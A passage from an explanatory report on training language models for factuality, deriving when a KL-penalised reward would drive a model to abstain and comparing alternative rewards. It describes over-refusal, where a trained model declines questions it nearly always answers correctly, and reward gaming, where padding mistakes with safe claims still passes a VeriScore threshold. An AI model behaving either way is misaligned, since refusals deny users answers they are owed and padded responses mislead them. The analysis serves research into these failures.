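Chen and colleagues argue that the simplest way to earn the reward while changing little is to keep correct answers and decline uncertain questions. An idealised calculation suggests that the penalty alone can't ensure this. Suppose the model can't distinguish between certain questions and would answer a share $q$ of them correctly. Abstaining earns 1 and attempting earns $q$ on average. If the model starts by abstaining with probability $p_0$, the rate $p$ that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty satisfies

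$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{(1-q)/\beta}.$$

With $p_0 = 1\%$ and $q = 99\%$, the best abstention rate is about 22% at β = 0.003 and over 99% at β = 0.001. At $q = 90\%$, it is almost 100% for both values of β. A fully trained model would therefore refuse questions that it nearly always answers correctly.

GRPO rescales the rewards, so the coefficients in the experiments may not correspond exactly to those in this formula. The trained Qwen3-8B still attempted 72.5% of GPQA questions, so it was probably far from this extreme. The length of training and the stopping rule may therefore have limited over-refusal as much as the penalty did. The ternary reward carries less risk of over-refusal because, even without a penalty, it favours attempting any question that the model gets right more than half the time.

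The researchers also tested three other rewards in place of the binary contradiction check. One gave 1 to any response with a VeriScore above 0.5, one used the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, and one used a factuality rating from 0 to 10. All three gave a worse balance between factual accuracy and AlpacaEval scores. The VeriScore reward is also binary, so a binary reward isn't enough on its own. It accepts a response in which almost half the claims lack support, so the model can pad its mistakes with safe statements and still get the reward.
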